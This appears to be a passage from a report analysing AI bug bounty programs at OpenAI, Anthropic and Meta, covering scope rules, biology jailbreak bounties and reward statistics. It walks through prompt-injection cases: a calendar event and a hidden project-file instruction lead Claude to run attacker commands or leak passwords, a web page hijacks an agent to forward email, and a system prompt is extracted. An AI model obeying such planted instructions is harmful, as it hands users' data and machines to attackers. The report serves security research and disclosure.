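On February 9, 2026, the browser security company LayerX described an attack that began with a Google Calendar event containing instructions to download and run a program. The victim had connected Claude to the calendar and installed an extension that could run commands. When the victim asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude ran the attacker's program.

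LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reported 50 affected extensions. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. That seems too high, because the attack needs a particular combination of tools and a vague request from the user. Still, an attacker who succeeded would control the whole computer, which is worse than any of the leaks above.

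Anthropic declined to fix the flaw and told LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is designed to resist. It argued that users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson confirmed this position and added that the attack works only if the victim has allowed the tools to run without asking first. Anthropic advised people to be as careful with these extensions as with any other third-party software.

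The point about permission is strong in one respect, because a user who had kept the confirmation step would have had a chance to stop the attack. But letting Claude read a calendar and run commands does not clearly mean agreeing that anyone who can add a calendar event may run commands too. LayerX argued that Claude should never pass calendar data to such a powerful tool without the user's informed consent.

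The dispute is over who is responsible for the permissions that made the attack possible, rather than whether prompt injection counts as model behavior. Anthropic considers the user responsible, so it could accept everything LayerX demonstrated about the attack's effect and still reject the report.

### Triage errors and real exclusions

A company may reject a report because the rules exclude it or because a reviewer misapplied them. The company's response when someone challenges the decision is usually the best evidence of which happened.

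| Report | First decision | What happened later | Error or exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image leak, November 2023 | Not applicable | Partial fix in December 2023 | Probably an error |
| False ChatGPT memories, May 2024 | Model safety issue | Memories could still be planted after the September fix | Unclear |
| Claude file interface, October 2025 | Out of scope | Anthropic declared it in scope | Error |
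| OpenAI log viewer, November 2025 | Not applicable | OpenAI reopened it | Error |
| Meta AI system prompt, December 2025 | Informative | No known change | Exclusion |
| Claude Desktop extensions, February 2026 | Outside the threat model | Anthropic repeated its position | Exclusion |

The Meta case is the simplest example of an exclusion. A researcher got Meta AI in WhatsApp to print its system prompt, the instructions Meta gives the model before each chat. *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp* compares the prompt to an application's source code and calls the technique prompt injection. But the researcher typed the requests himself and obtained nothing belonging to another user.

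Meta closed the report as informative after about a month, replying that methods for generating content that bypasses a model's safeguards "are not eligible for a reward". The reply is useful evidence of how Meta treats jailbreaks, which its main scope page does not mention. Meta also referred the researcher to a separate page of payout guidelines for generative AI and to a form for reporting unsafe output.

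Meta had made a similar decision about LlamaFirewall, its tool to protect AI applications against attacks such as prompt injection. Researchers at the shopping company Trendyol reported in May 2025 that about half of their test attacks got past it. Meta closed the report as informative on June 3 and paid no bounty, according to Cyber Security News. A filter that misses attacks makes the products that use it less safe, but the researchers had apparently not used the gap to steal anything from a Meta user.

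Researchers can also mislabel their own reports. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes how ChatGPT showed him what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use. He called it a prompt injection, although nobody had planted any text. A reviewer first closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it, fixed the underlying problem, rated it P1 and paid him $2,000.

According to Uzonyi's own record, OpenAI did not confirm that the information belonged to a real person. He argues that a reviewer should check such a report against the company's internal records before closing it, because an outsider cannot tell a leak from a hallucination. This would take longer than repeating a prompt, but it is the only reliable way to confirm a leak.

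These cases are a selective sample. Researchers have more reason to publish when they disagree with a decision, and confidentiality rules can keep accepted reports private. Several accounts also come from companies that sell security products and benefit from attention to a serious flaw. The cases therefore can't show how often reviewers make mistakes, or whether OpenAI's reviewers make more than Anthropic's.

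In both clear errors, the company changed its decision only after the researcher published. This is awkward for a company that asks researchers to keep flaws confidential until it agrees to their release. If PromptArmor had stayed silent after Bugcrowd closed its report, OpenAI might not have learned about the flaw in its log viewer. Clearer rules could prevent some of these mistakes, and OpenAI's new safety bounty in March 2026 explicitly included prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data.

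## 2025 to 2026: OpenAI adds separate bounties for biology jailbreaks and agent abuse

OpenAI started paying for reports of some kinds of model behavior in July 2025. It kept model behavior out of its security bounty and set up separate bounties instead. Researchers it selects can earn money for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer dangerous questions about biology. Since March 2026, anyone can also use a public safety bounty to report ways to abuse OpenAI's agents.

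### Biology jailbreaks, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.6

The first biology bounty covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required researchers to find one prompt that got the agent to answer all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry questions in a new conversation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial success.

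OpenAI opened applications for its biology jailbreak bounty on July 17, 2025, and planned to begin testing on July 29. It invited biology red teamers it already trusted, and considered others with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants briefly described their track record and submitted a 150-word plan.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), announced on September 5, kept the ten questions and both rewards but added the condition that the prompt work "without prompting moderation". OpenAI does not define this phrase, but it presumably means that the automatic checks around the model must not flag the conversation. A researcher whose prompt got full answers to all ten questions would then not win if a filter flagged one of them. The condition makes the bounty a test of the whole product, including the filters, as well as the model's training to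 refuse.

OpenAI changed the challenge more in 2026. Applications for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened on April 23, and testing ran from April 28 to July 27. The program covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) pointed out that a jailbreak that worked in ChatGPT on the web or through the API would not count. The challenge now had five questions, all on biology, and the terms no longer included the $10,000 reward for using several prompts.

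| Announced | Product | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 5, 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Number not announced, on biology | $50,000 |

Having fewer questions probably made the challenge easier. In the simple model from Anthropic's researchers, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of success at each step, and so about an 8 percent chance of getting through five questions and a 0.6 percent chance of getting through ten. The real difference could be much smaller, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards once is likely to do so again, and because OpenAI could have chosen harder questions.

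By requiring a single prompt, OpenAI also avoids an argument over how much a technique can change between questions and still count as universal, which Anthropic faced in its public demonstration. But the requirement makes the challenge narrower than a real attack, because someone who wanted to build a weapon could write a new prompt for every question or work toward each answer over a long conversation.

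On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a standing program, in which it reviews applications as they arrive. It doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, compared with a maximum of $35,000 in Anthropic's biology program. People testing GPT-5.5 had 18 days to earn the higher amount. OpenAI also offered the reward for "a universal jailbreak", whereas under its earlier terms only the first would earn it. It may be willing to pay more than one person, although it has not said so directly.

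### Results and the question of GPT-6

OpenAI does not name a winner or say how many jailbreaks succeeded in any of these announcements. Participants can't publish this information themselves because they sign a nondisclosure agreement, which, under the terms of the first three bounties, covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

OpenAI doubled the GPT-5.5 prize in July with 18 days left, which weakly suggests that no one had won it yet, since OpenAI would have had less reason to raise a prize already won. But it may have wanted the same reward for both models, or more than one jailbreak.

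When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said that part of the evidence that the model was harder to jailbreak came from "internal and external jailbreak testing." According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Those could include prompts from the biology bounties, but the overview does not mention the bounties.

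OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer safety report on the same model, describes automated tests on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other models wrote the attacks, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show whether Astra resists jailbreaks in general or only the kind it was trained on. The tests don't measure how well Astra would resist a biologist with a few free weeks and a chance to earn $50,000.

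An outside test of a later model shows how much more OpenAI could disclose. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17 and described the work in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave it several versions, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. An early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, presumably the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous biological material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

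All the versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. A bounty participant attacking the finished product would have seen only refusals, and would not have known that almost all of the protection came from the classifiers. SecureBio could find the weakness because it could remove one layer of protection, and OpenAI let it publish the finding.

It is unclear whether the biology bounty covers GPT-6 models. OpenAI said in July that the program would cover its most advanced models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", which suggests it would add later ones. But it also said that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after July 27 and that it would tell its researchers about any changes. A late-October copy of the notice from OpenAI (2026) still names only GPT-5.6, more than seven weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI may have added Astra and told only the participants. If it didn't add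 Astra, its largest published reward for a jailbreak applied to a model that was no longer its most capable.

### A public bounty for abuse of agents

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on Bugcrowd. The program accepts reports of "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Most of the listed problems involve agents, including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, and connectors, which link ChatGPT to a user's other services.

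The first category, third-party prompt injection, covers the kind of report that reviewers had struggled to classify. A report qualifies if an attacker's text can "reliably hijack" a victim's agent into doing something harmful or leaking the user's sensitive information. A researcher who gets someone's agent to delete files or send an insulting email does not also have to show a data leak.

In 2024, a reviewer closed Johann Rehberger's first ChatGPT memory report as a model safety issue. The report might have had a better chance under this rule, because storing a false memory could count as a harmful action. But OpenAI's examples of agents are its browser, ChatGPT agent and "similar agentic products", so a reviewer could still decide that an ordinary chat with memory is not an agent.

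OpenAI also accepts reports that one of its agents performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale. For example, a researcher might get ChatGPT agent to open hundreds of free accounts. Here the victim is OpenAI, and no attacker has hijacked another person's agent. OpenAI does not say how many repetitions count as "at scale".

If the same agent bought up hundreds of concert tickets from another company, the report would fall into a broader category for other potentially harmful actions, where the researcher must show "plausible and material harm". OpenAI does not define the phrase, but "plausible" suggests that the harm could realistically happen outside a demonstration, and "material" suggests that it would matter to someone. Emptying a user's bank account would be material, unlike opening the wrong web page, but the researcher would still need a believable explanation of how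 an agent could come to do it.

It is less clear whether the bounty covers an agent's own mistakes. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that an eligible issue must be a flaw in a product's design or implementation that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm. If an agent asked to remove duplicate photos deletes the whole album, the user is harmed but no attacker is involved. A researcher reporting the problem would probably have to show that someone could trigger the deletion on purpose.

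The bounty also covers flaws in connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives unauthorized data access and actions carried out under someone else's account as the examples of harm. A calendar invitation that gets an agent to send email from the user's account would be one such case.

OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP to follow the terms of service of the other companies involved, which could rule out some useful tests. For example, if a calendar company forbids security testing, a researcher cannot use its service to show what a malicious invitation does to ChatGPT, even with their own account. OpenAI can't give permission on the calendar company's behalf. The researcher may be able to build a small calendar server instead, but a reviewer might then doubt that the attack works on the real service.

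### Hidden reasoning and account controls

OpenAI pays for reports of model output that reveals "proprietary information related to reasoning". Its reasoning models work through a problem in a long internal chain of thought before they answer, so a prompt that got a model to print reasoning OpenAI meant to keep private could qualify. OpenAI does not explain why it wants these reports, but a competitor could presumably use leaked reasoning to train its own model.

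The bounty could pay a researcher who gets a model to print its private reasoning. This is an exception to the 2023 exclusion of "the content of model prompts and responses", because the flaw is the response itself. It harms no user and doesn't require breaking into a server. The same bounty would normally pay nothing for getting a model to print instructions for a crime. OpenAI understandably protects its own secrets, but this category has less to do with public safety than the program's name suggests.

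It is also hard for researchers to prove that a model has revealed its real chain of thought, because the model can generate a convincing fake and outsiders have no copy of the original to compare. OpenAI can check its own records, so it helps if researchers supply the exact time and conversation along with the prompt. OpenAI also accepts reports of other flaws that expose its proprietary information.

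The remaining category, account and platform integrity, covers ways to bypass checks for automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a suspension or ban. An example would be a flaw that lets a banned scammer return by changing one browser setting. This may not count as a security vulnerability, because the scammer might only get access to the same features as any new customer.

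If a flaw gives users access to features, data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI's announcement directs reports to its security bounty. Quinn's article instead lists such access among the things the safety bounty rewards.

### What a researcher has to prove

Suppose a researcher suspects that a web page can hijack the Atlas browser's agent and make it forward a user's email. To test this, they set up two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and fill the victim's inbox with invented messages. They then put malicious text on a page that only they can find and ask the victim's agent to summarize the page.

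Both precautions follow from the rules, which ITPro says require researchers to own any account they use as a victim and to avoid putting real accounts at risk. Planting the text in the comments on a popular website, as in the attack Tenable described, would be more realistic, but it could also hijack the agent of anyone who read the page.

The report must also include "a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations". For the email attack, the researcher could suggest that Atlas ask the user before sending anything to a new address. "Train the model to ignore malicious instructions" would probably be too vague. OpenAI says it wants to reward bug fixes and cannot reward "requests for general product improvements".

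This requirement is unusually demanding for outside researchers, who cannot see how OpenAI built the product. They can often identify the last step of an attack, such as sending the email, and recommend a check there, but they are much less likely to know why the model followed the page's instructions. The rule therefore favors reports of problems that can be fixed in the software around the model, and it could discourage researchers who have found a serious weakness with no obvious fix.

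### Ten trials and the 50 percent threshold

For third-party prompt injection, OpenAI requires that the behavior be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". It does not specify in its announcement how many trials researchers must run or whether they can choose which to report.

If the researcher runs the email attack ten times and it works five times, the result meets the threshold, but the attack's true success rate could be quite different from 50%. If each trial is independent and the attack works with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten trials is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials succeed. The chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities for five through ten successes.

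For an attack that works exactly half the time, that sum is 638/1,024, or about 62 percent. Such an attack meets OpenAI's threshold but would fail a ten-trial test about 38 percent of the time. The table compares tests of ten and 100 trials.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 50 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
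| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | More than 99.9% |

Ten trials can separate an attack that almost always works from one that almost never does, but not much else. If five of the ten succeed, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 81 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 50 percent, the researcher would need at least nine successes.

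Selective reporting makes this worse. A researcher whose attack works 30 percent of the time could run three sets of ten trials and send OpenAI only the best one. The chance that at least one set reaches five successes is about 39 percent. OpenAI can repeat the attack itself, but if it also uses only ten trials, it will sometimes reject a good report or accept a weak one. It may also have updated the model since the researcher's test, in which case the two sets of trials would test different versions.

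Requiring a minimum success rate makes triage easier. If a reviewer tries an attack three times, one that works half the time will succeed at least once in about 88 percent of cases. One that works a tenth of the time will succeed at least once in only about 27 percent, so the reviewer may close a genuine report as impossible to reproduce.

However, the success rate is a poor measure of harm when an attacker can try again or reach many people. An attack that hijacks 5 percent of agents falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, but if 1,000 agents read the malicious page, the attacker gets about 50 victims. OpenAI uses a much stricter standard in one set of jailbreak tests described in the GPT-6 Astra system card. The attacker gets multiple attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help every time. An attack that works 10 percent of the time would make the model fail a ten-attempt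 test about 65 percent of the time.

The threshold may also become harder to meet as models improve. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks in OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through outside material, up from 96.23 percent before. That is an average, so it doesn't rule out a few very reliable attacks. If four attacks in 1,000 each worked half the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 99.8 percent. OpenAI's bounty would pay for those four, but not for a larger group of attacks that each work 10 percent of the time.

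OpenAI's announcement applies the 50 percent figure only to third-party prompt injection. ITPro reports that issues across the whole program must be "consistently reproducible", but gives no number. An attack that fails half the time may not count as consistent, so a researcher reporting another kind of agent abuse cannot be sure that 50 percent would be enough.

### Routing between two programs with different rewards

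OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports and can move them between the two programs "depending on scope and ownership". This should prevent a repeat of some earlier failures, in which a reviewer closed a report because it belonged elsewhere. A researcher no longer has to decide correctly whether the leak of a user's email is a safety or security problem before anyone reviews the report.

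The choice of program could still affect the reward. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues with clear steps to fix them. The security bounty's maximum was $100,000 when the safety bounty opened. OpenAI sets the amounts at its discretion in both programs.

Many attacks on agents could fit either program. If a malicious page makes Atlas send a user's private files to an attacker, that is a third-party prompt injection that leaks data, which the safety bounty lists by name. It also has a "directly verifiable security impact" on an OpenAI product, as the 2023 exception in the security bounty requires. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which team would own such a report, or whether the researcher would be paid under the rules of the program that accepts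 it. A researcher with good evidence of a data leak has a financial reason to try the security bounty first.

OpenAI's $7,500 maximum is low compared with Meta's rewards. Meta offers up to $130,000, more than 17 times as much, for a prompt injection that affects a single user of its Muse agent. OpenAI might treat the most serious attacks as security flaws and pay more for them, but researchers deciding which program to work on would have to guess, whereas Meta states the larger figure in its rules.

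Quinn reported that OpenAI had rewarded two submissions in the safety bounty's first few days, at an average of $500. The security bounty's average was $590.95 over the previous three months, so the two programs' average rewards were much closer together than their maximums. Two submissions are too few to show what OpenAI usually pays for agent abuse, and there are no later public totals to compare with the results Meta published for Muse.

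OpenAI does not appear to have changed the safety bounty's categories or thresholds since March either. It raised its security rewards in November 2026, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports no increase for the safety bounty. Public criticism has also been about the security rewards, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* described as rather low compared with what competitors paid. That complaint would apply more strongly to the safety bounty, which pays at most $7,500.

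### What OpenAI reversed and kept from 2023

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, giving as examples those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* describes the second exclusion as covering issues that are "easy to find or already widely known", but OpenAI's wording is about how easy the information is to find, not the jailbreak. A new jailbreak therefore earns nothing if it produces only what a search engine would.

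The examples leave it unclear whether more harmful jailbreaks qualify. OpenAI first says, without qualification, that jailbreaks are out of scope, and directs people to its private bounties for particular types of harm. It then says that "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact" are out of scope, which suggests that a bypass with such an impact might qualify. The first rule would exclude a jailbreak that reliably produced a working plan for bank fraud, but the second might not. The safest reading is that OpenAI would reject it unless the researcher could also point to a specific flaw that OpenAI could fix.

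OpenAI may also reward a problem outside its listed categories, case by case, if it creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In the earlier example, a researcher who reported that OpenAI's phone app lacked the weapons filter would have earned nothing in 2023. In 2026 they could argue that the fix is discrete, since an engineer only has to turn on the filter. OpenAI might still decide that the report doesn't show user harm, because the instructions endanger someone other than the user who asked for them.

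The word "discrete" comes from OpenAI's April 2023 argument for excluding all model safety issues. In the safety bounty, OpenAI applies the same test to each report, and a problem with a model's behavior can pass if the researcher identifies a practical fix. This is an improvement, and it answers part of the objection that the 2023 rule excluded easily fixed problems along with hard ones.

The biology bounties are a clearer reversal. A universal jailbreak is very different from a discrete bug, and OpenAI pays for these reports to strengthen its safeguards, without asking participants to recommend a fix. It has made such reports manageable with a fixed list of questions, a small group of participants and, at first, a single main prize. Although its original argument was a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, it was a weak reason to exclude them all, because OpenAI could have run a similar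 contest in 2023 without paying for each new version of DAN.

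## May 2026: Anthropic opens its security bounty to the public

Anthropic opened its security bounty to everyone on May 7, 2026. Before then, anyone could report a flaw in its systems, but Anthropic paid only researchers it had invited. The public bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, which Anthropic handles through its invitation-only safety bounty and several other channels.

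### From unpaid reports to a public bounty

In October 2023 Anthropic was testing a way for AI companies to tell each other about serious risks in their models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* does not mention paying outsiders who find such risks. The company also had rules for outside researchers by March 2024, when Longpre and colleagues criticized its safe harbor.

On August 6, 2024, Anthropic opened a vulnerability disclosure program on HackerOne, which took reports from anyone but paid nothing. HackerOne keeps dated copies of the program's rules, which show how Anthropic changed them over the next 21 months (Anthropic, 2026).

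The first version was short and generic, and did not mention AI models. On September 3 Anthropic replaced it with longer rules that excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses".

It also weakened its safe harbor. In August it had promised to treat research that followed the rules as authorized, and to make that known if someone else sued the researcher. In September it dropped both promises. It still promised not to take legal action itself, but only if it decided, "in our sole determination", that the researcher had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules.

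Anthropic then made several smaller changes:

- **September 27, 2024:** Researchers had to use a HackerOne email address for test accounts and label their web traffic with their username.
- **October 25, 2024:** Anthropic gave a new email address for jailbreaks.
- **February 14, 2025:** Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. They still had to wait for written notice.
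- **October 7, 2025:** Researchers had to confirm that the work was their own and let Anthropic share their reports with other companies to fix a flaw.
- **February 23, 2026:** Every report needed a working demonstration. Anthropic could close theoretical or false reports that came from automated scanners or that an AI had written.

In a summary of its safety practices dated August 28, 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it ran private bounties on HackerOne, including one for security vulnerabilities. It did not say when the security bounty began.

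| Date | Who could report a security flaw | Who could earn a reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2024 | Anyone, through the disclosure program | Nobody, as far as is known |
| August 28, 2025, or earlier | Anyone, through the disclosure program | Researchers in the private bounty |
| May 7, 2026 | Anyone, through the public bounty | Anyone who meets the rules |

Two people who found equally serious flaws in early 2026 could therefore have been treated very differently. The unpaid program also took reports about some of the software behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Glama's *Codebase MCP* reproduces a March 2025 copy of a security notice with instructions to report flaws in one of Anthropic's MCP toolkits to that program.

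Anthropic published the public bounty's rules on the evening of May 7, UTC, and closed the disclosure program to new reports about 14 minutes later. It said it would handle reports it had already received there "as before", presumably without payment. Someone who reported a flaw on May 6 may therefore have earned nothing, though a report two days later could have earned thousands of dollars.

### Core systems, non-core systems and new products

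The bounty divides Anthropic's systems into core and non-core, and pays more for vulnerabilities in core systems. Anthropic's published policy does not list the systems in each group, but it includes two rules that help determine which group a system belongs to.

Anthropic treats a product in beta or "Research Preview" as non-core for a month after its initial release. Many of its agents start this way. The rule limits what Anthropic pays while a product is new and probably has many flaws, but early users are also most exposed then. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in the first week could earn more by waiting until the month is over, but someone else might report it first, and Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce.

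The second rule concerns GitHub Actions, automated jobs that run when, for example, someone proposes a change to a project's code. Anthropic treats flaws in these jobs as non-core unless the researcher shows that they affect a core system. If an outsider could use such a job to change a core product's code, the report could earn the higher reward.

The policy does not mention MCP, the protocol that connects Claude to outside tools. A flaw in Anthropic's own MCP code would fit under "infrastructure and code", but a flaw in another company's MCP server might not. Anthropic may pay $100 when it coordinates a third party's fix, so a report about an outside server could still earn that amount.

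### Which flaws count

The public bounty's policy does not list the flaws Anthropic accepts. The clearest examples are on the help page for Anthropic's safety bounty, which lists technical flaws that count as security issues rather than safety issues. These include misconfigured systems, ways to gain extra permissions, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser.

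Anthropic does not pay for denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system), social engineering, physical break-ins or attacks involving an insider. It also excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker gets a program to load a malicious version of a component it relies on.

Some of the exclusions are hard to interpret. Anthropic lists "account takeovers" as out of scope, although a flaw that lets a stranger take over any Claude account would be among the most serious a researcher could find. Anthropic probably wants to stop people from attacking real users' accounts, since the only example it gives is guessing the passwords of other people's accounts. But its research guidelines already ban such attacks, and a reviewer who read the exclusion literally could reject a report of a serious flaw.

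The rules on zero-days (flaws that become known before a fix is available) also conflict. Under one, Anthropic decides case by case on public zero-days that have had a patch for less than seven days. Under another, it excludes widely publicized zero-days until the patch is 30 days old. A flaw with a five-day-old patch could fall under both. Anthropic can still pay for excluded flaws at its discretion, but a researcher can't know in advance whether it will.

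### The rule that divides security from safety

Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Unlike OpenAI's similar 2023 rule, Anthropic's makes no exception for issues with a directly verifiable security impact.

The policy also doesn't mention prompt injection. When Johann Rehberger reported the Claude file interface flaw in October 2025, the public rules had the same two gaps, which may help explain why a reviewer rejected his report. Anthropic later said that data exfiltration of this kind was in scope, but the new policy, published seven months after his report, doesn't say so. Including that statement could have prevented similar mistakes.

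A researcher therefore has to rely on the general description of the bounty. If planted text makes Claude send a user's files to an attacker, it is probably best to focus the report on the code that let the files leave and treat the planted text as one step in the attack. Anthropic normally wants one flaw per report, but it lets researchers combine several to show their impact.

Where a reporter should go depends on what they found and whether they have an invitation:

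| Finding | Where to report it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A server bug that exposes other users' chats | Public security bounty | Yes |
| A universal jailbreak for biological threats, found by an invited researcher | Invited safety bounty | Up to $35,000 |
| The same jailbreak, found by anyone else | Public form | None mentioned |
| Most other jailbreaks and harmful answers | Email | None mentioned |

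Possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 have had their own HackerOne program since July 2026.

Anthropic's directions to these channels are inconsistent. The security bounty gives one email address for jailbreaks, while Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), on the company's website, gives another. That policy dates from February 2025 and does not mention the bounty, but Anthropic still names it as the governing policy in its security.txt, a file that tells researchers where to report flaws on a website. The same file links to a HackerOne form that now serves the bounty. A researcher who starts from that file could submit a report without learning that it might earn money or that it needs a working demonstration.

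Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also does not say that it can move a report sent to the wrong program. Its legal protection for model research is weaker too, because its safe harbor covers efforts to find and disclose vulnerabilities under the security policy but, unlike OpenAI's, does not explicitly cover research on model behavior.

### Rewards and the launch statistics

At launch, Anthropic reportedly offered $100 to $5,000 for flaws in non-core systems and $250 to $10,000 for flaws in core systems. Each range had four severity levels. The reward table is not part of the policy text, so the policy's version history can't be used to verify the amounts.

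The top reward for a flaw in a non-core system is half that for a core system. Anthropic offers three and a half times as much for a universal biology jailbreak as for the worst flaw in a core system. In May 2026, OpenAI instead offered more for security flaws, with a maximum of $100,000, compared with $25,000 for a biology jailbreak.

Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. It sometimes responds to an attack on an agent by warning users instead of changing the product, in which case the researcher may receive $100 for an attack that still works.

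At launch, HackerOne's statistics reportedly showed $550,835 in total payments, with 429 reports and $199,450 in payments in the previous 90 days. Nearly all of the money must have gone to invited researchers, since the public could not earn rewards before May 7. At the 90-day rate, paying out the total would have taken a little over eight months, and the private bounty had existed for at least that long.

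Dividing $199,450 by 429 gives about $465 per report, but the average reward was presumably higher, because the 429 reports would include duplicates, mistakes and out-of-scope reports, which earn nothing. The average would be about $2,300 if one report in five earned a reward, or about $930 if half did.

The payments in the 90-day total also may not all be for reports received in that period. If a researcher reported a flaw in January and Anthropic paid for it in March, the payment would count toward the total, but the report would not. A report that arrived on May 5 would be counted, but would add nothing to the payments if Anthropic had not yet decided whether to pay. To calculate the average reward, you would need the number of rewards Anthropic paid in the same period.

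### A malicious file in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. An attacker could publish a useful-looking project and hide text in its introductory file telling any coding agent to run a command that sends the user's passwords to the attacker. A developer might then download the project and ask Claude Code to explain it.

Whether a report of this attack qualifies depends largely on what the developer agreed to. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer for approval before sensitive operations, which according to Anthropic include commands that fetch material from the web, such as `curl`. If the developer sees the command and approves it, Anthropic would probably reject the report, because the permission system worked even though the model followed a planted instruction. The policy does not address this situation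 directly, but Anthropic used a similar argument about permission when it declined to fix the Claude Desktop extensions.

The answer changes if Claude Code runs the command without asking. For instance, an attacker might write the command so that the software wrongly classifies it as harmless. The developer would not have approved the command, and the flaw would be in Anthropic's code.

But the researcher might still not be paid. In May Anthropic said it was working on a broader fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt. It still welcomed such reports, but warned that it would probably close a report as a duplicate if the fix would cover the flaw. That is reasonable if the fix solves all these problems at once, but an outside researcher can't check whether Anthropic already knew about a particular flaw or expects a future fix to cover it.

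The developer could also have turned on a mode that accepts edits automatically. Anthropic says that Claude Code can then change files and run a fixed set of simple file commands in the project's folder without asking, but must still ask before running other commands. The hidden instruction could make Claude Code add the password-stealing command to a file in that folder, which the developer's code editor might then run automatically. Anthropic explicitly does not consider this a vulnerability in Claude Code, because the user is responsible for turning on the mode.

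This version of the attack could do as much damage as the one in which Claude Code skipped the prompt, but here the developer agreed to the edits in advance, although they may not have realized that another program would run the edited files. The exclusion covers only files in the project's folder, so it would not apply if Claude Code changed a file outside that folder without asking.

Before any of this happens, users must confirm that they trust a codebase the first time they run Claude Code in it, and must do the same for a new MCP server, according to Anthropic's documentation as of August 2026. A file that made Claude Code run a command before the user answered would be a strong basis for a report. The case would be weaker if the user had started Claude Code in non-interactive mode, which turns this check off. Trusting a project also does not necessarily mean agreeing to every command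 hidden in it, so a later permission prompt still matters.

Researchers should prove the attack on their own computer with a harmless command, such as one that creates an empty file. Anthropic tells them not to exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists. The report must include steps that let Anthropic repeat the attack. Unlike OpenAI's safety bounty, Anthropic's policy sets no minimum success rate, so it is unclear how Anthropic would treat an attack that works one time in four.

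### Changes since May 2026

A copy of the bounty's policy history from June 13, 2026, contains only the May 7 version. No later revision is known, but the rules may still have changed. The note about Claude Code's permission prompt is the most likely to be out of date, because Anthropic described the work as temporary. Once the fix is in place, a new way around the prompt should have a better chance of earning a reward.

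## March 2025 to November 2026: OpenAI raises its security rewards

OpenAI has raised its security bounty rewards twice, in March 2025 and November 2026. The first raise applied to rare findings that OpenAI considers exceptional, and the second mostly to ordinary serious flaws. As far as is known, neither made more kinds of reports eligible. Jailbreaks, for example, remained ineligible when the maximum reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000. Between the two raises, researchers reached OpenAI's internal code through a website outside the bounty's scope, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

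### A higher maximum and temporary bonuses

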